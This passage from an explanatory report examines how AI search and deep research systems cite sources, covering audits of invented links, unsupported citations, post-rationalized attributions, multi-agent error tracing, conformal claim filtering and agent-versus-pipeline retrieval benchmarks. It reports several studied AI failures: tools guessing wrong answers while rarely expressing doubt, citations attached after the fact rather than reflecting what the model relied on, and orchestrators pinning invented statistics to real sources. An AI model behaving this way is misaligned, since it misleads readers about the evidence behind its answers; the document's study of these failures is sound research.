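| Last year's policy also required a receipt. | Last year's policy | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds arrive within five days. | None | – | No |

Two of the three citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 2/3, or 67%. Two of the four sentences have the support they need, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%.

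A system can improve either score without improving the answer. If it deleted the wrong citation from the second sentence, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. If it attached both pages to every sentence, recall would rise to 75%, because the second sentence would now cite last year's policy. But only three of the eight citations would support their sentences, so precision would fall to 37.5%.

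### Invented and misdirected references

A reader can't check a claim against a source that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address didn't load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

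| System | Addresses | Invented (%) | Dead links (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| Both agents pooled | 15,430 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Eight models with ordinary web search, pooled | 7,839 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The results from two deep research agents don't establish that such agents generally invent references more often than ordinary search models do. The agents' pooled rate was higher, but Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of their web addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the eight search models combined. The rates are also approximate, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

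The number of invented web addresses is easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano also ran the program, but it kept suggesting addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

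A working link can still lead to the wrong page. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any excerpt into Google returned the original article among the first three results. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT was wrong about 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses.

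The test measures whether a tool can trace a quotation to its source, not whether the tool's own claims have support. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers. In those cases a tool could reasonably have declined to answer, but most guessed instead. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more correct answers and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they declined less often.

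### How often the cited page supports the claim

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, asked nine public search and research systems 303 questions and reported results as of August 27, 2025. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Citation accuracy, their name for citation precision, is the share of marks in the citation grid that also appear in the support grid. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the answer's sources supports it, whether or not the statement cites them.

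| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6 | 50.3 |
| You.com deep research | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5's deep research mode did far better than its ordinary web search, but its 12.5% should be treated with some caution. *DeepTRACE* also gives this mode exactly 87.5% for relevant statements, necessary sources and thoroughness of citation. Separate measures are unlikely to match so exactly by chance, so this might be a copying error. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. If almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements the audit had excluded as irrelevant.

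The language model that judged whether sources supported the answers agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks. About 15% of the sources also couldn't be read during the audit.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on research questions. The eleven commercial models cited working links at least 94% of the time, and more than 80% of their citations led to pages on the right topic. But the cited page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 Mini did worst among the commercial models.

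Support also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately.

The scoring method may explain part of this decline. It compares a statement with one cited page at a time, so "The refund period fell from 30 days to 14" would fail if neither policy page gives both figures, even if the answer cited both pages. Reports based on more searches probably contain more sentences that combine facts from several pages. The method also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, although it may belong only to the last one.

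### Why two audits of AI Overviews disagree

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of Google's AI Overviews between March 13 and April 21, 2026, by searching for trending topics. They extracted 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

The true share may be lower. The program couldn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they might have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims also failed because the forecast had changed by the time the program opened the page.

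Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they asked Google 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

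The health topic alone doesn't explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their own small group of health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues note that they used more complex questions and a different model as the judge. That model was stricter than human coders. It agreed with them on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements only the humans found support. The 56.7% figure already corrects for this; the uncorrected figure was 47.1%.

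The two audits also used different rules. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page that the overview cited anywhere, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that particular statement. Applied to the four-sentence refund answer, the rules used in these audits give quite different failure rates:

| What counts as a failure | Failures in the refund answer |
| --- | --- |
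| The address is invented (Rao and colleagues) | 0 of 3 citations |
| No page listed with the answer supports the statement (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, Xu and colleagues) | 1 of 4 sentences |
| The statement has a citation, but the cited page doesn't support it (Agnoli and colleagues) | 1 of 3 cited sentences |
| The statement lacks a citation that supports it (citation recall) | 2 of 4 sentences |

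The same answer can therefore be 0%, 25%, 33% or 50% wrong. The audits also used different questions, judges and models, so their figures can't show whether one company's system is better than another's or whether systems have improved since 2025.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate or complete, and overviews without citations (40.4%) scored about as well as those with them (39.2%). One possible reason is that the model often answers from parametric knowledge and the citations come afterwards. The study can't confirm this because it didn't test the same model without retrieval.

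A citation can support a claim even if the answer didn't depend on the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the answer depended on that source. Suppose a model uses what it learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a passage to cite. If it picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it picks one about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither. Attaching a citation after the fact like this is called post-rationalization.

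Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model cites the passages it relied on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and asked it to answer with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. The originally cited passage was still available, so a model that cites what it relied on should not switch its citation to the altered passage.

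In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead. Similar edits moved the citation to the edited document for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset based on web pages.

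Three search agents, including Search-R1, were trained from the same model with rewards mainly for correct answers, and they did no better. Two stayed close to the original model's rates, and the third was slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, because their rewards don't depend on which passage they cite. The agents weren't allowed to search in this test, though, so they might cite differently when they choose their own evidence.

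The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the added words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the cited passage either, since the answer may have come from the model's training.

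Whether a citation needs to show what the model used depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who only wants to confirm the refund period needs a page that supports it, even if the model didn't use that page, but someone investigating why the assistant gave a wrong answer needs to know what it relied on. Systems that add citations in a separate final step, as Anthropic's citation agent does, can record which sources support a statement but not necessarily which sources it came from.

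### Where errors enter a multi-agent system

In a deep research system, a statement may pass through several agents before it reaches the report. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. Any of them can change a fact or lose its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues traced these errors by comparing each agent's output with the input it received, rather than with the original web pages. An agent that writes a false note therefore fails, but another agent that accurately repeats the note passes. For each sentence in the output, their program looks for supporting passages in the input, sets aside any without a citation, and then checks whether the sentence includes the citations it needs.

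Suppose the orchestrator receives notes giving the 14-day period with a citation to the current policy, the 30-day period with a citation to last year's policy, and an uncited remark that refunds take five days. It could make four kinds of error:

| Error type | What the orchestrator writes | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The period is 60 days, citing the current policy | Nothing in the notes supports it |
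| Uncited input reliance | Refunds take five days | The notes give no source for this |
| Uncited output | The period is 14 days, with no citation | It dropped the citation in the notes |
| Insufficient citations | The period fell from 30 days to 14, citing only the current policy | It needed both citations |

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

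Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had errors, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several documents and 70.8% of those in the researcher's notes. The orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences but introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports.

One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. The tracing method also makes the orchestrator look worse, because it works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds that made an error. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator gets the blame.

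About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. Most of MS-Agent's errors also involved citations, some of which pointed to an agent's internal notes instead of a source. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, 95% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations. The orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source. The comparison suggests that the strength of the model affects the type of error, but the systems differ in other ways too.

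The findings led Hirsch and colleagues to try two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Orchestrator receives source snippets instead of the researcher's notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Orchestrator is told not to use information without citations | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

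Both changes require few resources and left the quality of the reports almost unchanged. But the gains in recall are uncertain because each score has a standard error of three to four points. The verdicts of the method's judge, GPT-5 mini, also matched those of human annotators on only 76% of the sentences they reviewed.

### Removing claims to meet a reliability target

Conformal factuality removes the claims most likely to lack support from an answer, using a threshold that gives a statistical guarantee. Rehman and Yeh tested it on agentic RAG in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), where they credit earlier work on the idea to a 2024 paper by Mohri and Hashimoto.

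The system first answers a set of calibration questions, and a judge labels every claim in those answers as supported or unsupported. A separate scoring rule, which doesn't use the labels, gives each claim a score *r*. For each calibration answer *i*, the method records the highest score among its unsupported claims:

$$V_i=\max_{j\,:\,\text{claim }j\text{ is unsupported}} r_{ij}$$

A threshold above *V<sub>i</sub>* would remove every unsupported claim from that answer. If the answer has no unsupported claims, *V<sub>i</sub>* is minus infinity, because any threshold would do. To reach a target of 1 − α with *n* calibration questions, the method sorts these values from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as its threshold:

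$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, with values of 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.75, and the target is 80%. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.61. In a new answer about refunds, the claims might score as follows:

| Claim | Supported? | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The period is 14 days | Yes | 0.82 | Kept |
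| Last year it was 30 days | Yes | 0.70 | Kept |
| Last year's policy required a receipt | Yes | 0.55 | Removed |
| Refunds arrive within five days | No | 0.35 | Removed |

The filter removes the unsupported claim but also loses a supported one.

The method guarantees that, in at least 80% of new answers, all the remaining claims will have support. If the new question is like the calibration questions, its *V* is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question wouldn't stand out statistically if it were mixed in with the calibration questions. The assumption would fail if the company calibrated on questions about refunds and customers then asked about data protection, or if the company later changed the model or the documents.

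An agent that searches differently for each question doesn't break this assumption, as long as it treats calibration questions and new ones the same way. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hold overall while failing for a difficult type of question. It also depends on the judge's labels being right.

Rehman and Yeh tested the method with an agent that could search up to three times per question. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna:

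| Dataset | Target | Questions that still get an answer (%) | Claims kept (%) | Remaining answers with full support (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100 | 100 | 81.4 |
| | 80% | 97.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |
| | 95% | 36.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100 | 100 | 65.3 |
| | 80% | 79.3 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| | 95% | 17.2 | 10.7 | 89.1 |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
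| | 80% | 98.5 | 98.2 | 85.7 |
| | 95% | 51.2 | 43.2 | 95.6 |

At the 95% target on Natural Questions, the filter left 83% of questions with no answer, and only 89.1% of the remaining answers were fully supported. The filter still met its guarantee because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and so counts as a success. Including the empty answers, the success rate was about 98%. A filter that deleted everything would score 100%, so the guarantee means little unless it is reported with the share of questions that still get an answer.

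The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, which still answered between 21% and 60% of questions at the 95% target. Each model judged the support for its own claims, so the rates can't show which one is more reliable. Rehman and Yeh also didn't run the same test with a fixed search, so their results don't show whether adaptive retrieval makes the losses larger or smaller.

The scoring rule probably explains much of the loss. It multiplies each passage's similarity to the query that found it by the passage's similarity to the claim, and takes the highest result. This measures whether a claim and a passage are about the same thing, not whether the passage entails the claim. "The period is 14 days" and "The period is 60 days" would both be very similar to the current refund policy. Because unsupported claims can score well, the threshold has to be high, so it also removes many supported claims.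 On Natural Questions, about 76% of the original claims had support, and a rough calculation suggests that the 95% filter removed about seven in eight of those.

The small calibration set also makes the filter stricter. With 30 questions and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the threshold equals the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set. One unsupported claim with an unusually high score can therefore determine how much the system deletes. A larger set would make the threshold depend less on any one claim.

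The filter runs after the agent has stopped searching, so it can only delete claims. Some unsupported claims need a different fix. If the refund answer cites the wrong page for last year's 30-day period, a system could look through the pages it already has and correct the citation. If none of those pages supports the claim that refunds arrive within five days, it could search for one that does before deciding whether to delete the claim.

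## Do agentic systems beat fixed pipelines, and at what cost?

An agent can beat vanilla RAG even if its control over the search adds nothing. For example, agents usually rewrite a question before searching, but a fixed pipeline can do that too. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested vanilla RAG, an enhanced pipeline and an agent on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and scored how well each one ranked the right documents. Vanilla RAG scored 66.2 out of 100, the enhanced pipeline, which rewrote every claim, scored 81.1, and the agent scored 83.1. Enhanced RAG is therefore the fairer comparison for an agent, since it achieved most of the agent's 17-point lead over vanilla RAG.

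### An agent and a pipeline on the same questions

Their study, from January 2026, used four datasets: FEVER, Natural Questions, FiQA (questions about finance) and CQADupStack-English (a forum about English usage, where the system has to find earlier posts that answer the same question). The agent's only tool was search, because extra abilities would have confused the comparison. GPT-4o ran the agent and rewrote the pipeline's queries, and a separate test of final answers used Qwen3 models of four sizes.

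The researchers scored the search results with NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here rel<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the document in place *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and *Z* is the sum for a perfect ranking. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes any lower. Multiplied by 100, these are the scores in the test of query rewriting:

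| Dataset | Vanilla | Enhanced | Agentic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiQA | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| CQADupStack | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Average | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |

Results varied by dataset. Vanilla RAG did best on FiQA and CQADupStack, so rewriting made those searches worse. Nearly all of the pipeline's average gain over vanilla RAG came from FEVER, and most of the agent's average lead over the pipeline came from Natural Questions. It's hard to say how much of that lead came from letting the model choose, because the pipeline always searched with a made-up answer, and one with a different rewriting prompt might have done as well as the agent on Natural Questions.

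The ranking reversed when Ferrazzi and colleagues tested ways of improving the list of documents after a search:

| System | FiQA | CQADupStack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | 45.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Pipeline with a reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Pipeline with a reranker and rewriting | 51.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Agent | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The pipeline's reranker reordered the top 20 documents for every question. The agent could improve its list only by searching again. It did so in 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents in those cases were the same as before. The agent performed slightly worse than vanilla RAG. This comparison tests the effect of having a reranker as much as the effect of letting an agent control the search, and Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents a reranker too.

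### An agent that searched too little

Each system also had to decide whether to search at all. The researchers mixed in-scope questions, which the corpus covered, with an equal number of out-of-scope questions written by GPT-4o. They left out Natural Questions, where any question is in scope. Recall here is the share of in-scope questions for which the system searched, precision is the share of its searches that were for in-scope questions, and F1 combines the two.

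On finance and forum questions the agent was nearly perfect, with F1 scores of 98.8 and 99.8, compared with 95.7 and 96.6 for the pipeline's router. On FEVER it scored only 64.6, and the router 87.9. Ferrazzi and colleagues blame the agent's low recall of 49.3% on its searching when it shouldn't have. Needless searches lower precision, though, and leave recall unchanged. Precision follows from the two published figures:

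$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.646\times0.493}{0.986-0.646}\approx0.94$$

About 94% of the agent's searches were for claims that needed one. With 500 in-scope and 500 out-of-scope questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Needed searches made | Needed searches skipped | Needless searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline's router | 422 | 78 | 38 |
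| Agent | 247 | 253 | 17 |

The agent made fewer needless searches than the router, but it skipped half of the needed ones. In another inconsistency, the paper reports the gap in F1 as 28.8 points in its text and 23.3 in its table. If the text is right, the agent's precision was about 74% and it made about 88 needless searches, still far fewer than the 253 needed searches it skipped.

The paper's explanation matters because a designer who believed it would tell the agent to search less, which would make its results worse. Many FEVER claims concern well-known people and places, so the agent may have skipped searches and relied on what its model had learned in training. Its answers may often have been right, but without searching it has no evidence to show the reader.

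The skipped searches also can't have counted as failures in the agent's FEVER ranking score of 83.1, because a system that found nothing for half the claims could score at most about 50.

### Final answers and running costs

Better search results don't guarantee better answers, so Ferrazzi and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each answer did what the question asked. These are the percentages it accepted:

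| Qwen3 model | FiQA, pipeline | FiQA, agent | CQADupStack, pipeline | CQADupStack, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 51.4 | 58.4 | 51.6 | 15.4 |
| 4B | 90.9 | 87.3 | 95.7 | 81.8 |
| 8B | 93.7 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| 32B | 95.5 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 91.3 |

The pipeline did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers conclude that the two designs benefit equally from a larger model, but the forum results don't fit this conclusion well. The pipeline reached its best score with the 4B model, while the agent was still improving at 32B, presumably because its model has to make decisions as well as write. The judge is a weak point in the forum test. It agreed with human annotators on the better of two answers 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators agreed with each other only 71.9% of the time.

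The agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on FiQA and 3.9 times as many on CQADupStack. It produced 1.7 and 2.0 times as many output tokens, respectively, and took about 1.5 times as long. Depending on a provider's prices for input and output tokens, the agent would cost 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as the pipeline on FiQA and 2.0 to 3.9 times as much on CQADupStack.

Writing the answer and rewriting the query took nearly all of the pipeline's own time, in about equal parts. Reranking, the module that improved the document list most reliably, took at most 2%.

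The study compared one simple agent with one pipeline, using models that are no longer current. An agent with more tools or a stronger model might search again more often and more effectively. But for questions that a single good search can answer, the study gives little reason to pay for an agent.

### Questions that need many searches

Some questions can't be answered with one search, because the second query depends on what the first one finds. BrowseComp, a 2025 test for web agents, has 1,266 hard questions, such as identifying a person from several obscure clues. On the live web, a better score may come from a better search engine rather than a better agent. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore moved 830 of the questions to a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking that the corpus held the evidence for every clue.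 With the corpus fixed, researchers can change the agent and the retriever separately.

The original tests paired each model with BM25, a method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with embeddings (%) | Searches per question with embeddings |
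| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1 32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 raised accuracy by 60 points with the same embeddings, while replacing BM25 with embeddings raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence, but it failed as an agent because it averaged less than one search per question.

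The tests don't include a fixed pipeline, but the retrieval figures indicate how one would fare. With the whole question as a single query, the top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents using embeddings and 1.2% using BM25. Even the top 100 results of one embedding search contained 47.7% of the evidence, while GPT-5's 22 searches, which returned at most about 109 documents in all, found 79.0%. With BM25, one search found 4.7% and GPT-5 found 61.7%. The retriever was the same and the number of documents was similar, so the improvement came from the agent's queries.

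A pipeline that splits the question into parts before searching would do better than one that sends a single query, but the benchmark probably puts that design at a particular disadvantage. To fill the corpus with misleading documents, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected Google's results for them. A pipeline that split questions the same way would retrieve many of those misleading documents.

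Small models gain much less from being agents. *CAFE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on BrowseComp-Plus, where 4.4% of its answers exactly matched the reference. After training that included learned feedback on its searches, 7.7% did.

### The same model in different programs

By November 2026, the benchmark was close to solved. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%, above the 93.5% that GPT-4.1 scored in 2025 when given all the evidence. The paper compares three harnesses (the code around the model) using the same models and the same index of passages. The Tongyi DeepResearch harness uses a second model to summarise pages, and OpenResearcher lets the agent open documents and search within them.

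CORE first retrieves 300 passages by embedding. A reranker then compares every token of the query with every token of each passage and adds up the best matches:

$$s(q,p)=\sum_i\max_j\; h_i\cdot v_j$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the *i*-th query token and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the vector of the *j*-th passage token. The program keeps ten passages and uses the same token scores to find the best-matching stretch of each, roughly a tenth of the passage. The agent sees only these snippets, but it can ask for the text around any of them. If a later search finds a snippet again, the program replaces it with a short reference.

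Vuong and colleagues also used two much larger corpora, with 6 million Wikipedia articles and 553 million web documents. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Harness | BrowseComp-Plus | Wikipedia | 553 million documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7 | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| | OpenResearcher | 91.5 | 42.7 | 56.1 |
| | CORE | 94.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 |
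| Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.7 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| | OpenResearcher | 80.7 | 25.9 | 22.8 |
| | CORE | 87.1 | 34.1 | 35.1 |

In all three harnesses, the model decides when to search and when to stop, so these differences of up to 21 points come from parts that the designer fixed, not from whether the system is agentic. Such parts can easily determine the result of a comparison between an agent and a pipeline.

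Vuong and colleagues argue that CORE's advantage grows with the size of the corpus, since CORE with GPT-5.4 leads OpenResearcher by 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 8.6 on Wikipedia and 12.3 on the largest corpus. This is less convincing than it looks, because OpenResearcher got only 8.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions wrong, which left little room for a larger lead. CORE's error rate was about 41% lower than OpenResearcher's on BrowseComp-Plus, 15% lower on Wikipedia and 28% lower on the largest corpus, so there is no steady trend. The largest corpus also has only 57 questions, so the 12.3-point lead there amounts to seven questions.

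### Does a strong agent still need a good retriever?

An agent can try another query when the first one fails, so a strong one might manage with simple keyword search. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, tested this with BM25, which scores a document *d* for a query *q* like this:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

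Here *f*(*w*, *d*) is the number of times the word *w* appears in the document, IDF is higher for rarer words, |*d*| is the document's length, and *L* is the average length. *b* controls how much long documents are penalised, and *k*<sub>1</sub> controls how much repeated mentions of a word add to the score. At the software's default *k*<sub>1</sub> of 0.9, ten mentions in a document of average length count only 1.7 times as much as one. That suits short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus average over 5,000 words, and a single mention in a document that long may mean little. Hsu and colleagues raised *k*<sub>1</sub> to 25, so that ten mentions count 7.4 times as much as one, and raised *b* from 0.4 to 1.

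On 100 questions, this change alone raised GPT-5.4 from 64% correct to 82%. The agent made about 23 tool calls per question and had a five-minute limit in both cases, so the improvement didn't come from working longer. Even a strong agent evidently benefits from a better retriever. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers chose the settings using 100 questions from the same benchmark, and the tuned system scored only 73.3% on all 830.

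Whether embeddings would add anything to well-tuned keyword search is harder to tell. Hsu and colleagues compare their system with two earlier ones that also used GPT-5:

| GPT-5 with | Correct (%) | Evidence documents shown to the model (%) | Searches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default BM25 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 23.2 |
| Embeddings | 73.0 | 79.0 | 21.7 |
| Tuned BM25 and tools for browsing and reading | 74.6 | 62.7 | 11.1 |

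The tuned system did slightly better than the one with embeddings, but it could also page through its results and open documents, while the earlier systems saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. This greater access to the evidence probably explains much of its score. In Chen and colleagues' tests, letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same retriever.

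Hsu and colleagues emphasise that their system "surfaced" over 90% of the evidence with GPT-5. That figure counts any evidence in the search results, up to 1,000 per search, most of which the model never received. GPT-5.4 received 70% of the evidence. In CORE, which uses embeddings and a reranker, the same model retrieved 94% and answered many more questions correctly. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the retriever, but the results suggest that keyword search left room for improvement.

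Embeddings do not always keep their advantage. When Chen and colleagues added millions of ordinary web pages to the corpus, bringing it to 9.8 million documents, the lead of embeddings over BM25 with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. In code, the choice of search tool seems to matter even less. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gave a coding agent 96 tasks and measured how often it edited exactly the right files. Its score varied by only about 0.04 out of 1 between embeddings, a keyword index and grep (a command that finds exact text). On a subset of 30 tasks, changing the language model moved the score between 0.03 and 0.30. Programmers refer to functions and variables by exact names, which probably helps keyword search.

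*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets agents search BrowseComp-Plus with terminal commands and no index. Hsu and colleagues object that this kind of search assumes someone can narrow down the relevant documents in advance, which is difficult when a collection is very large or keeps changing.

How the model searches also matters. With the same tuned BM25 and tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 54.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 69.8% and GPT-5.5 83.1%. Haiku scored lowest even though it made the most searches, 32 per question. Hsu and colleagues read the logs of questions that only GPT-5.5 got right and found that both it and Opus sometimes guessed a candidate and searched for it. If the guess didn't fit, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, while Opus often kept searching for more about the same wrong candidate.

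### Does a check help, or just the extra work?

An agent that checks its evidence usually uses more computation than one that doesn't, and more computation can raise scores by itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the small model gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 34.6% at its highest. At the highest setting, it reasoned for longer and made 24 searches per question instead of two, with no added evidence check.

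Suppose, for illustration, that each search uses 3,000 tokens and checking its results uses another 1,000. An agent that makes 12 searches and checks them all uses 48,000 tokens, enough for 16 searches without checks. A fair test would therefore compare 12 checked searches with 16 unchecked ones, because a comparison with only 12 unchecked searches would attribute to the checks any improvement that came from using more tokens.

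Vuong and colleagues' ablation controls for part of this. They added CORE's parts one at a time, using an open 30-billion-parameter model trained for deep research:

| Version | Correct on BrowseComp-Plus (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 4.6 |
| Embedding search only | 62.6 |
| With reranking and snippets | 70.8 |
| Also with expansion around snippets and removal of repeats | 80.1 |

Reranking, a form of relevance check, came with a gain of 8.2 points. All the versions that searched had the same context length limit, so the better ones couldn't read more at once. But that limit didn't cap the number of searches, and the reranking step also shortened each result, so relevance alone may not explain the gain. The benefit also depends on what else the agent can do. OpenResearcher, which has no reranker but lets the agent open documents, scored 79.9% with the same model and index, almost as much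 as the full CORE system.

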